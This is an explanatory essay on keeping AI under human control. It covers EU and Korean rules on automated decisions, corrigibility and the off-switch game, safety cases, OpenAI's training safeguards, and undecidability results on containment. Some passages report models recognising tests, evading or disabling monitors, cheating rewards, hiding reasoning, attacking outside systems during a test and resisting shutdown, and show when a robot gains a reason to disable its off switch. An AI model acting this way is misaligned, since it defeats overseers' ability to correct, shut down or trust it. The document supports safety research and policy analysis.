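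Under guidance from European data protection authorities, a company can't avoid the rules on "solely" automated decisions by having an employee approve whatever the computer recommends. The guidance requires meaningful involvement by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision.

In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice made the rule even harder to avoid. A German bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score from SCHUFA, a credit agency. She asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The agency described its method in general terms but refused to reveal how it weighted her data, because it considered the weighting a trade secret. It also argued that the banks made the decisions, not SCHUFA.

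The court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that a low score led to a refusal in almost all cases. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, nobody would have had to explain the score, because the bank didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it and the rule would not have covered the agency.

The ruling could also apply to the hiring tool if the recruiter rarely looks at anyone below the top 100. But the court didn't say how often a person has to depart from a score before the score stops counting as the decision.

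### What counts as an explanation?

The GDPR also entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. The Court of Justice interpreted this phrase in February 2025, in a case about the credit assessor Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated check had found that she wasn't creditworthy.

According to the court, the assessor must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data, in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. Telling her how far different data would have changed the result may be enough.

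Suppose everyone starts with 100 points, gains 5 for each year at their current address and loses 30 for each unpaid bill. They need 90 points to get a contract. A woman with two years at her address and one unpaid bill has 100 + 10 − 30 = 80 points. A useful explanation would be that she would have had 110 points without the unpaid bill, and that two more years at her address would also have been enough. She could then check whether the bill was hers.

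A company could produce this kind of explanation for a neural network without knowing how the network works, by changing the inputs and running it again. So the ruling requires explainability more than interpretability. That makes the requirement practical, but many different changes might have reversed the decision, and a company could mention only the least embarrassing ones. The applicant might learn that a higher income would have helped and never find out that her postcode counted against her. The court requires companies to explain the principles "actually applied", which should rule out an explanation that is true but misleading, though a customer would struggle to detect one.

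If a company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the customer may see. This procedure addresses only the kind of opacity that Burrell attributes to secrecy.

*Article 86* of the AI Act (European Commission) adds another right to an explanation, which covers most of the high-risk systems in the Act's annex. If a deployer bases a decision on such a system's output, and the decision significantly affects someone in a way that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, that person can demand a clear account of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. The article doesn't use the word "solely", so the right also covers decisions that a person made with the AI's help. In *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026),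 the European consumer organisation BEUC insists that the explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively.

Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. It will therefore probably remain secondary to the GDPR, according to an article published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme. It is also unclear when Article 86 will take effect in practice. It formally applies from August 2026, because the 2026 amendments didn't postpone it. But the rules that classify systems as high-risk start only in December 2027, and until then a company could argue that the right doesn't cover any systems.

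Amendments to the GDPR proposed in the same package were still under negotiation in August 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The Commission's original proposal would have let a company treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it.

### General-purpose models

Articles 13 and 14 apply to systems with a high-risk purpose, but many AI models have no single purpose. The Act places separate duties on providers of these general-purpose models. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, according to a timeline by FEDIL, Luxembourg's industry federation. Providers must document how they built and tested the model, help companies that build on it to understand its capabilities and limits, and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of open-source models are exempt from some of these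 duties.

The most capable models must meet further requirements because they may pose a "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk if training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Providers must test these models, including by trying to make them misbehave. They must also reduce the risks they find, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents.

None of these duties is equivalent to Article 14. A provider doesn't have to show that a particular person can understand and override the model, or that its developers can explain its behaviour. This makes some sense, because a supervisor needs to know what the model is for. But it means an AI agent can do a lot of consequential work without a legally required supervisor, as long as nobody intends it for a use on the high-risk list. The Act also generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, although an agent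 can do damage during a test, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face.

### South Korea's AI Framework Act

South Korea's AI Framework Act took effect on 22 January 2026, nearly two years before the EU's duties for high-risk AI take effect. It applies to "high-impact" AI in areas such as health care, energy, loans and hiring. Companies must manage the risks, protect users, provide for human supervision and keep records showing they have done so.

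Companies must also have a plan for explaining the AI's results, the main criteria behind them and the data used to develop it. In one respect this is broader than what the Court of Justice requires, since the training data may have nothing to do with a particular applicant. But companies only have to explain these things as far as is technically feasible. The harder a model is to understand, the less its maker may have to explain, so companies have little incentive to choose a model that is easier to understand.

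The Korean law also requires human supervision but, unlike Article 14, doesn't list the abilities supervisors must have. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000, and a company that neglects supervision would normally first be ordered to correct the problem. The government also promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. In the EU, a company that breaks the rules on high-risk systems can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for smaller firms. Korea has the advantage of finding out earlier how such rules work, but a large developer could easily afford the Korean fine.

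### Losing the ability to understand a model

Neither law specifies what a developer should do if it is becoming less able to understand or supervise its own models. Meta addressed this in a 2026 company policy, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*. It defines loss of control as a situation in which people lose, and can't feasibly regain, the ability to direct, modify, contain or shut down AI systems that could have a significant effect on the world.

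Many disasters could happen only if two means of control failed. Meta looks for those failures and treats each as a catastrophic outcome in itself, without trying to list all the disasters that might follow.

Meta could lose the ability to evaluate a model's safety before deployment if AI sped up research so much that new capabilities appeared faster than anyone could test them, or if a model recognised tests and behaved differently in them. Meta could also lose the ability to monitor a model in operation if the model disabled its monitors or learned to evade them.

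If deploying a model could contribute substantially to one of these scenarios, Meta rates the risk as high and promises not to deploy the model until safeguards have reduced the risk to moderate or lower. If continuing to develop the model could contribute substantially, Meta rates the risk as critical, and development may proceed only if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels". Meta also promises to report changes in training that make its models harder to interpret. This promise would probably cover a fall in monitorability like the one OpenAI reported for GPT‑6 Astra.

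This policy fills a gap in Article 14, which is based on the assumption that someone can oversee the system once the provider has supplied the right tools and instructions. But Meta writes the tests, and its own chief AI officer and director of alignment and risk decide what the results mean. Meta can also change the policy. In 2025 it refused to sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, which lists loss of control among the risks developers should assess.

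Testing is also technically difficult, because a model that can recognise tests might hide this ability in the test designed to detect it. Meta says it takes such behaviour into account when it evaluates models, but this mostly restates the problem. It would be safer to treat doubt about whether the tests work as a reason not to deploy. The policy partly does this, because it also allows Meta to rate a risk as critical if it can't adequately estimate how likely or severe the risk is.

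### Green's criticism

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 policies. Some restrict decisions made solely by machines, some emphasise that officials may overrule the algorithm, and others require human involvement to be "meaningful". The policies rest on the assumption that people can supervise algorithms, and Green uses experimental evidence to argue that this assumption is mostly false.

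In his view, the policies fail to help and also do harm. A government that wants to use a flawed algorithm can answer its critics by pointing to the official who checks each decision. This makes the algorithm seem acceptable, and the official becomes a moral crumple zone. The same might happen in a company. If the hiring tool discriminates against older applicants, the employer can say that a trained recruiter made the final choice.

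Green therefore wants to move the burden of proof from the supervisor to the institution. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all for the decision in question and provide evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. The public could then review this justification, and the agency would need democratic approval to go ahead.

The AI Act doesn't rely on oversight alone, which partly answers the charge that oversight excuses flawed systems. It also sets requirements on accuracy, data and risk management, and Article 14, its oversight provision, is meant especially for risks that remain after a provider has met them. But if supervisors can't deal with those risks, the system is still less safe than the Act assumes.

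Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price (2023) point out that a human in the loop can have purposes other than correcting errors. The person may be there to justify a decision, treat someone with dignity or slow a process that would otherwise move too fast. A woman who has lost her benefits may want to explain her situation to someone who can listen, even if that person is no more accurate than the computer. This is a good reason to keep a right to human intervention, but an agency that gives this reason should not also claim that the human makes the algorithm safe.

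Other researchers accept Green's evidence but think institutions can compensate for people's weaknesses. In a 2023 article, Johann Laux proposed designing oversight on the assumption that supervisors may be incompetent or have bad motives. For instance, they would have to give reasons for their decisions, which others could review. Green's proposal allows for such oversight. A hospital with a trial like the Swedish one on breast screening, for example, would have the evidence he demands.

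The most difficult objection is that waiting can harm people. Recruiters and officials make biased and careless decisions without any algorithm, and nobody requires them to prove that they are good at their jobs. If an agency has to spend two years testing an algorithm that is better than its staff, people will suffer from the staff's mistakes in the meantime. So it is fairer to compare the algorithm with the way the institution decides now than with a perfect decision.

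In many cases an institution could make this comparison without putting anyone at risk. It could run the algorithm on real cases for several months while staff decide without seeing its recommendations, and then test on past cases whether reviewers improve them. This would be feasible for frequent decisions whose quality someone can judge afterwards, such as many decisions about benefits, but it would be much less informative about rare disasters.

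## Which technical safeguards could keep people in control?

An institution can learn little about rare disasters from trials on past cases, and a supervisor may not notice one in time. Engineers therefore also try to build control into the machine. They can limit what it can do, design it to accept correction, or prove that it will stay within certain bounds. They can also refuse to switch it on until someone has shown with evidence that it is safe enough.

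### Limiting what a system can do

Suppose a company uses an AI agent to pay its suppliers. The agent's purpose is narrow, since it only matches invoices with orders. It has few permissions, so it can prepare payments of up to £5,000 a day but can't add a new supplier. Its actions are reversible, because the bank holds each payment for 24 hours and an accountant checks the list every morning. If the accountant overlooks a day's mistakes, the company loses at most £5,000, whatever has gone wrong inside the model. The main attraction of such limits is that people can work out the maximum loss without understanding the model.

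*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) applies a similar idea to the whole AI industry. It proposes that companies build "tool AI", which can be very capable but does not combine high autonomy, broad generality and superhuman intelligence. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players of the board game Go, is superhuman at Go but can do nothing else. A program that bids at auctions acts autonomously but is neither general nor especially intelligent. A system with two of the three properties would be more useful but also riskier, and people would have to manage it much more carefully.

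Tool AI can still do harm. *Engineering the future*, a chapter of Keep The Future Human, compares it to a chainsaw rather than a pet tiger. Aguirre thinks people would lose surprisingly little by stopping at tools. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, needed only about a hundred-thousandth of the computation that went into GPT-4. He accepts that cures for diseases would take longer, and people dying of those diseases now might object to the delay, but he argues that almost everyone would still benefit if humanity waited until it could build more powerful systems safely.

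A more practical difficulty is keeping the three properties apart. Aguirre admits in a footnote that improving one of them a lot tends to improve the others, and that a very general and capable system may be easy to make autonomous. For example, an "oracle" that only answers questions becomes an agent if someone writes a short program that carries out its answers as commands and reports the results back to it. He suggests training models that are bad at planning, or oracles that avoid questions about what to do. It is also hard to keep a system narrow. Even a seemingly narrow task like driving requires extensive knowledge of the world to do safely.

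Isolation can also fail, as it did when the agents in OpenAI's July 2026 test attacked Hugging Face even though OpenAI had meant to keep them away from outside systems. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) concludes from this that developers shouldn't rely only on a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, to contain highly capable models. The company now trains its frontier models without live internet access, surrounds them with several barriers, and has teams of its strongest models try to break out. These attempts are a good way to find gaps, but if the models don't escape, that shows only that they found no way out in the time they had, and a more capable successor might find one.

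Limits on a model's access also become harder to maintain once it is deployed. A developer can cut a model off from the internet during training, but customers want agents that can use their computers and accounts. OpenAI accepts that as models gain broader access, it has to depend more on *alignment* (a model acting as people intend) and on controls in the surrounding system.

### Corrigibility

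If a limit fails, people can try to switch the system off, but a capable system might prevent this. *Corrigibility* is a system's disposition to accept correction, modification and shutdown. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) lists four conditions for it that Nate Soares and colleagues proposed in 2015. A corrigible agent tolerates or assists its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, doesn't manipulate or deceive them, tends to repair broken safety measures, and preserves their ability to correct it as it develops.

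A system can have a reason to resist shutdown even without a survival instinct. If an AI agent runs Wiener's bottle factory and its only goal is to make as many bottles as possible, it has a reason to stop the owner from switching it off, because it would then make fewer bottles. The computer scientist Stuart Russell makes the same point about a robot servant: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead".

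One possible safeguard is to make an agent indifferent to shutdown, but this is difficult to get exactly right. The philosopher Elliott Thornley studied agents that can prevent someone from pressing a shutdown button, leave the button alone or press it themselves. He proved that, under certain assumptions, an agent that prefers what will happen if it keeps running will reliably prevent the press, while an agent that prefers what will happen after shutdown will press the button itself. One assumption is that the agent cares only about the results, not about whether it has interfered with the button.

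Thorstad doubts these arguments show that people couldn't shut down an agent about to cause a catastrophe. His dog would rather eat the disgusting things it picks up on walks, but it drops them when he asks. An agent might likewise prefer to keep running but still prefer to stop if someone asks it to. It might also have other goals, such as respecting what people want, that could outweigh self-preservation. Some current models have resisted shutdown in some experiments, but Thorstad points out that the most comprehensive study involved no serious harm and that clearer instructions largely removed the behaviour.

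He is right that an agent *could* have such preferences, but developers can't assume that a large model has them, because they can't read its preferences from its weights.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that has a reason to keep its off switch working. The robot is designed to do what is best for a human but is uncertain what that is. It can take a possible action without asking, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off. Switching the robot off has a value of 0 for the human.

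Suppose the robot estimates a 60% chance that the action is worth +10 to the human and a 40% chance that it is worth −20. If it acts without asking, the average result is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2. If it defers to a human who never makes mistakes, she will allow the action when it is good and stop it when it is bad, so the average is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. The robot does best by deferring because the human knows whether the action is good.

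The robot no longer has a reason to wait if the shutdown is unrelated to what the human wants. If lightning cut the robot's power half the time, waiting would be worth half of −2, or −1, and the robot would do better to switch itself off.

Now suppose that the robot is 95% sure the action is worth +10, and that the human makes the wrong choice 20% of the time. Acting is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 20 = 8.5. If the robot defers, the human allows a good action 80% of the time and a bad one 20% of the time, so deferring is worth 0.95 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.05 × 0.2 × 20 = 7.4. The robot now has a reason to disable the switch, even though its only goal is still to do what is best for her.

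| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Human error rate | Act | Switch off | Defer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0% | −2 | 0 | **6** |
| 60% | 20% | −2 | 0 | **3.2** |
| 95% | 0% | 8.5 | 0 | **9.5** |
| 95% | 20% | **8.5** | 0 | 7.4 |

Let p be the robot's confidence that the action is good, G the gain if it is, L the loss if it isn't, and e the human's error rate. Deferring is better than acting only if

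(1 − e)(1 − p)L > e × p × G.

The left side is the harm the human will prevent on average, and the right side is the benefit she will block by mistake. The imaginary reviewer who turned 10 errors into 34 failed a similar test, but this one also accounts for how much each mistake matters. In the last row of the table, the left side is 0.8 and the right side is 1.9. The robot would defer if the human erred less than about 9.5% of the time, or if the bad outcome were worth −50 instead of −20.

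A machine should sometimes ignore its passenger. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine an automated car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, and they say it would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch. An overconfident robot is more worrying. If it is 95% confident when the evidence justifies only 60%, it will act without asking, and the average result will be −2. Asking the human, though fallible, would have raised the average to 3.2.

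The paper also covers actions that could have any value. If the robot's belief follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², its incentive to defer is

Δ = σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × P(C).

Here π is the probability that the human allows the action, and π′ is how quickly that probability rises as the action gets better for her. E averages over the robot's beliefs, and P(C) is the probability that she overrules its best guess. The robot defers when Δ is positive. The robot's uncertainty therefore makes it more willing to defer, as long as the human is generally more likely to allow better actions.

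A designer can't just make the robot uncertain about everything, because it would then have no basis for choosing which action to propose. In the simulations, the robot produced the most value when it was exactly as uncertain as the evidence warranted. Additional uncertainty strengthened its incentive to defer but made it less useful, especially when it had more actions to choose from.

### What the game leaves out

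In the game, the robot can learn about the human's wishes only from what she does with the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot with another source of information might disable the switch, consult that source and then decide for itself.

The robot may also have information that the human lacks. *The Oversight Game* (2025) cites work by Garber and colleagues showing that such private information can lead even a well-meaning agent to resist shutdown. Suppose a control system detects that a valve has jammed, but the operator's gauge looks normal. If the system predicts that she will stop a necessary emergency procedure, it has a reason to prevent her from doing so. Such cases will probably become more common as systems learn more than their operators can.

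The most important assumption is that the robot already wants what is best for the human. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) describes getting an AI agent to want this as a difficult open problem. If the agent in the bottle factory wants only bottles, the owner's objection gives it no information about how to make more of them. Developers of current language models also have no setting that controls how uncertain a model is about human wishes.

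*Corrigibility Transformation* proposes a way to modify any goal so that an agent pursuing it accepts shutdown and neither prevents nor causes it. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proposes a small set of separate goals and claims that they guarantee corrigibility in a version of the off-switch game. *The Oversight Game* describes this approach as *lexicographic*, meaning that the goals have a strict order of priority. If keeping the off switch working ranks above the task, no amount of confidence about the task can justify disabling the switch. This removes the problem in the last row of the table, but someone still has to get a neural network to adopt those priorities.

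Developers can try to keep people in control through training, by rewarding models that defer to people and penalising those that avoid shutdown. *The Veto Variable* (2026) attributes to the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano the view that such training could make corrigibility stable. However, a model that defers in training may not defer in unfamiliar circumstances, which is when people most need an off switch. Thorstad is concerned instead that the technical solutions designed for the shutdown problem impose a high "safety tax" by worsening performance. Whether the worse performance is justified depends on how likely a model is to resist shutdown when it matters, and nobody has measured that well.

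### Guaranteed safe AI

A mathematical proof could in principle guarantee how a system behaves without anyone having to trust its goals. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and colleagues, among them Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark, propose a design with three parts:

- The *world model* describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings.
- The *specification* states, also mathematically, which effects are acceptable.
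- The *verifier* produces a proof, which others can check, that the AI meets the specification if the world model is correct. Where certainty is impossible, it may instead prove an upper limit on the probability of failure.

Suppose an AI controls the pump that fills a town's water tank. According to the world model, the pump raises the water by at most 3 cm a minute and takes at most 2 minutes to stop, and the level sensor is never wrong by more than 3 cm. The specification requires the water to stay below 200 cm. An engineer adds a short program that stops the pump when the sensor shows 190 cm, whatever the AI orders. The water is then at most 193 cm high and can rise by at most another 2 × 3 = 6 cm, so it never goes above 199 cm.

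The engineer has proved this without knowing anything about the AI. Keep The Future Human's chapter says people may be able to prove properties of such "wrappers", and gives as an example of a property worth proving that humans can shut the system down.

However, the tank will overflow if heavy rain gets in through a broken roof, because the world model doesn't include rain. The specification may also be wrong. A tank that never overflows can still run dry, since nobody specified a minimum level. The proof contains no error in either case, so checking it again wouldn't help.

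Even for ordinary software, a proof of correctness depends on assumptions that can be false. In 2009 researchers completed a proof that seL4, the core of an operating system, does what its specification requires. They needed roughly 200,000 lines of proof for fewer than 10,000 lines of code, and had to assume that the hardware worked correctly. In 2018 other researchers revealed Meltdown and Spectre, flaws in common processors that allowed programs to read data they had no permission to access. A proof that assumes the processor works correctly can't rule out flaws like these.

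A world model for an agent that can email anyone would be much harder to write. The model would have to predict how people will react, and the specification would have to define which reactions count as harm. Developers can reduce the danger by having the system stop when events don't match the world model, as the pump could if the water rose while it was off. But this works only if stopping is safe and the mismatch shows up before the harm is done.

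### Progress on proofs since 2024

Since the 2024 proposal, AI systems have become much better at finding proofs. That July, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof solved three of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students, writing its proofs in a language that lets a computer check every step. In 2025, Harmonic's Aristotle system solved five of six in the same language. If proofs become easy to produce, engineers may be able to verify much larger programs than seL4. The British research agency ARIA has also put £59 million into "safeguarded AI", a programme Dalrymple designed to develop the tools for this approach.

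Better proof-finding removes only part of the difficulty, because nobody has specified what a general-purpose assistant must never do as precisely as a competition problem is specified. Proofs about neural networks are also hard to scale. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved properties of networks that help drones avoid collisions, but each network had only 300 neurons.

Aguirre wrote in 2025 that people could prove simple properties of quite short programs, and called extending this to AI itself "a very ambitious program". No developer appears to have published such a proof for a frontier model acting in the outside world. General mathematical results may also limit what a verifier can decide. For now, proof looks most useful for the small programs around a model, such as one that stops a pump or one that checks whether an agent has permission to make a payment.

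### What is a safety case?

Most evidence about an AI system falls short of proof, so someone has to judge whether it is good enough. A *safety case* sets out the reasons for that judgement. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines it as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used such arguments.

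Aguirre wants every AI system to have a guarantee in proportion to its autonomy. The guarantee would state the probability of a failure and give "a reason to believe that number". The reason is usually harder to provide. Suppose a developer estimates that a model will attempt something dangerous in 1 of every 100 training runs, that monitors will miss 1 attempt in 20, and that the sandbox will fail to contain 1 attempt in 50. Multiplying these figures gives one undetected escape in 100,000 runs.

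This estimate is correct only if the failures are independent, and they may not be. A model clever enough to evade the monitors may also be good at escaping the sandbox. If the sandbox fails against half the attempts that the monitors miss, the rate of undetected escapes is one in 4,000. Over 1,000 runs, the chance of at least one would be about 22%, compared with 1% under the original estimate.

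The developer can't easily check the estimate by counting escapes, either. It would need about 12,000 runs without an escape to be 95% confident that the true rate is below one in 4,000, and those runs would have to resemble the ones it plans. The safety case therefore has to rely on arguments about why the safeguards work.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) describes several arguments a developer could use. For a weaker model, the developer can test for dangerous capabilities and argue that the model couldn't cause a catastrophe. For a more capable model, the developer has to argue that the safeguards are effective or that the model won't use its capabilities to cause one. Evidence that a model won't do something is harder to get than evidence that it can't, especially if the model recognises tests. The paper described safety case methods for frontier AI as still at an early stage. Britain's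 AI Security Institute (AISI) has been working on sketches of arguments for particular safety methods, which others could later use as parts of full safety cases.

### OpenAI's proposal for training

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. This stage of training rewards a model for doing tasks well. Models can become dangerous during it because they may earn rewards by cheating, and an agent can do damage before its release.

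The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* summarises the technical measures. Developers would have AI agents and people check the training tasks, so that training doesn't reward cheating. They would track whether models recognise that they are being tested. The programs that grade a model would not see its chain of thought, because a model that loses points for what it writes there may learn to hide its reasoning. Developers would repeatedly attack their own sandboxes to find weaknesses, and would keep tamper-proof records of what agents do.

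卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes the company's internal procedures more fully. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert within a set time, the training run pauses automatically. This sensibly reverses the Patriot's automatic mode, because a supervisor who is asleep or overwhelmed causes a delay instead of an accident.

Someone outside the group that wrote the safety case would have to look for flaws in it and write a "dissent report", and the training team would have to reply. The head of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist could each veto the run. If someone discovered a problem that undermined the safety case, the company would follow a plan for pausing every affected run. After a serious incident, the company would investigate the cause and publish its findings.

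The dissent report is probably the most valuable of these measures, because it gives someone the job of finding what the safety case leaves out. Barrett and colleagues' proposal to test whether decision-makers understand a safety case would complement it, since a veto is of little use to a chief scientist who can't see what is wrong. Even with both measures, everyone with a veto would still work for the company that wants the model.

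The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thinks the guidelines would be a huge improvement if OpenAI fully implemented them. Ideally, he would also give the board and technical staff vetoes. He would count an attempt to do harm as an incident even if a safeguard prevented it or the model gave up. This seems right, because an attempt the sandbox stops is still evidence about the model, and developers who count only successful escapes will learn about the problem later.

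He also worries about safety cases that list individual risks, which have the same weakness as Barrett and colleagues' register of gaps. He doubts that all the measures together would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because unexpected complexity emerges at each new level of capability.

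The September guidelines did not cover deployment inside the company or to customers. By 18 November, OpenAI was describing a system in which a model must pass one safety review before it moves from research to internal use and another before its release. The company says its safety advisory group may review these decisions and a committee of the board may oversee them, which is weaker than a promise that they will.

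At the end of November, OpenAI went further and proposed that developers across the industry show they have sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), the first threshold would focus on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. This would put the burden of proof on the developer, as Green wants governments to do with algorithms. It would also give developers a reason to keep models' reasoning readable. A model like GPT‑6 Astra, which is harder to monitor than its predecessor, would need stronger evidence from other sources to pass.

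## Do mathematical results rule out full control?

OpenAI's proposal can work only if developers can show that their safeguards are sufficient. Some computer scientists argue that this is mathematically impossible for a sufficiently advanced AI. The theorems they cite are sound, but most of them rule out only any single method that works for every possible system and never makes a mistake, rather than control itself.

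### Rice's theorem

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can correctly determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop or run for ever. Suppose such a checker existed. Someone could then write a program that gives its own code to the checker and does the opposite of what the checker predicts, for example running for ever if the checker predicts that it will stop. The checker would be wrong about this program, so no checker can always be right.

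In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended this result to almost every question about what programs do. Gumbau Mezquita (2026) gives the exact statement in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*. Let P be a set of behaviours, where a program's behaviour is the output, if any, it produces for each input. If some programs have a behaviour in P and others don't, no algorithm can decide for every program whether its behaviour is in P.

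For example, let P be "never outputs the launch code". Someone with a perfect checker for P could use it to find out whether any program T stops. They would write a new program that runs T, hides its output, and then outputs the launch code. The new program outputs the code if and only if T stops, so checking it for P would show whether T stops. Turing proved that no program can work this out for every T, so a perfect checker for P can't exist either.

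The theorem applies only to questions about a program's behaviour, not its text, so a checker can still count a program's lines. It also applies only to checkers that must give a definite answer about every program. A checker allowed to answer "don't know" could, for example, approve only programs that have no output instructions and answer "don't know" for the rest. It would never approve a dangerous program, but it would also fail to approve nearly every useful one. Better checkers can approve more programs, but there will always be some safe ones that they can't approve.

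Finally, the theorem concerns programs with unlimited memory. Real computers have limited memory, so in principle someone could test one in every state it can be in. This is little help in practice, because an input of only 1,000 bits can take about 10³⁰¹ different values. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* that checking each computer would require a much bigger one, which would itself need an even bigger one to check it.

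### The containment result

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016) applied this reasoning to AI in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, which appeared in a journal in 2021. They call a machine containable if some strategy stops it whenever there is reason to predict that it will harm people, and lets it act otherwise. Such a strategy needs a checker that predicts harm. They imagine a program that runs T and then harms people. As with the launch code, a perfect checker would reveal whether T stops, so no perfect checker can exist.

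This proof is about arbitrary programs. To apply it to a superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that the machine could run any program, that its input may be as complex as the state of the world, and that at least one of its possible actions harms people. These assumptions are plausible, but they aren't specific to superintelligence. A laptop that controls a crane could also satisfy them, apart from its limited memory. People can still make the crane safe by fencing off the area it can reach, without predicting what the laptop will do.

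The conclusion depends heavily on the definition of containment, which requires a strategy that never lets a harmful action through and never blocks a harmless one. The proof doesn't rule out a strategy that stops every harmful action but also blocks some harmless ones. Alfonseca and colleagues discuss complete isolation, such as in a metal cage that blocks radio signals, and object that people would then lose the machine's enormous benefits. This is a good argument against isolation, but it doesn't show that containment is impossible.

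Many engineers would reply that they don't need to verify all programs, only one that they have designed for verification. Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate this reply and argue that verification works only for highly restricted programs and inputs, such as those for scheduling trains, and that a machine meant to help with epidemics or climate change couldn't work under such restrictions. But engineers can verify a short program instead of the AI, like the one that stops the water pump. This safeguard works even if the AI can run any program, but a similar one is much harder to write for an AI that advises a government.

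Alfonseca and colleagues also compare containment to the busy beaver problem, which is to find the most that a program of a given size can write before it stops. In 1989 researchers found a program with five states, roughly five lines of instructions, that stopped after 47,176,870 steps. In 2016 they still didn't know whether another program of that size could beat it, and in 2024 an online collaboration proved that none can. So people can sometimes settle a particular case of a problem that no algorithm solves in general, but this one took 35 years even though the programs had only five states.

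### Building systems that people can check

Melo and colleagues accept that nobody can verify an arbitrary AI, so they propose that developers build AIs only from components that provably have the desired property, combined only in ways that preserve it. This method can produce infinitely many different verified systems.

A standard neural network has the useful property that it always finishes, because it performs a fixed number of additions and multiplications for each input. A second program, the "judge", can then check every output and replace any it rejects with a harmless default. The combined system provably never produces an output that the judge would reject.

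An AI agent can lose this property because it runs the network in a loop that may never end, which could leave the judge with nothing to examine. Melo and colleagues therefore want a hard limit on the number of steps. They acknowledge that such a limit makes it possible in principle to check whether a system is aligned, but doesn't make the system aligned or the check practical. Someone also has to write a judge that correctly tests for what people want. Proposals for guaranteed safe AI face the same difficulty in writing their specification.

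Gumbau Mezquita objects that these guarantees cover only a fixed system. An AI that rewrites its own code becomes a different system, and he proves that no algorithm can determine in general whether a certified property will still hold after the next rewrite. The proof again uses Rice's theorem, this time applied to whether the system stays safe after the change. He concludes that only narrow systems, which have stopped changing in any way that matters, can have a lasting safety certificate.

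That follows only if the AI is allowed to rewrite itself in any way. A developer could allow only changes that come with a proof that they preserve the property, or check each new version before it runs, as the robot company does in Barrett and colleagues' example. Gumbau Mezquita regards such measures as sacrifices, since they give up some of the system's generality, speed or certainty. He is right that they have these drawbacks, but engineers routinely make such sacrifices.

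### The law of requisite variety

People might know exactly what could go wrong but still have too few ways to respond. In the 1950s the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby described this limit in his law of requisite variety, which Chin and colleagues use in their account of control.

Suppose an office's heating has four settings, which keep the room 6, 10, 14 or 18 degrees warmer than outside. The outside temperature can take eight values, from 0 to 14°C in steps of two degrees. With only four settings, the manager has to use at least one of them for more than one outside temperature. The room will then be warmer on some days than on others, so she can't always keep it at the same temperature. The best she can do is limit it to two temperatures. If she adds 18 degrees when it is 0 or 2°C outside, 14 degrees when it is 4 or 6°C, and so on, the room will always be at 18 or 20°C.

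In general, a regulator with R responses to D disturbances can't reduce the number of outcomes below D/R. This is a best case because, as Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021) note in *Impossibility Results in AI*, the law assumes perfect information and infinite speed.

The law doesn't imply that the manager has lost control. If she wants the room within two degrees of 20°C, both outcomes are acceptable. A supervisor with fewer options than an AI has may likewise be able to keep the results within acceptable limits.

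The law also assumes that, under any one response, different disturbances lead to different outcomes. Some of the best safeguards are useful because they break this assumption. If an operator cuts the power to a pump, the pump stops regardless of what the AI has ordered, so one response deals with any number of disturbances. This works only if the operator acts in time and stopping the pump is safe.

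Where the assumption holds, tools, rules and institutions can supply much of the missing variety. A heater with a continuous dial gives the manager more responses, and insulation reduces the disturbances that reach the room. A rule limiting a company's AI agents to 20 approved commands can also reduce disturbances. An organisation with 100 specialists can respond to more kinds of failure than one manager can, if each problem reaches the right specialist.

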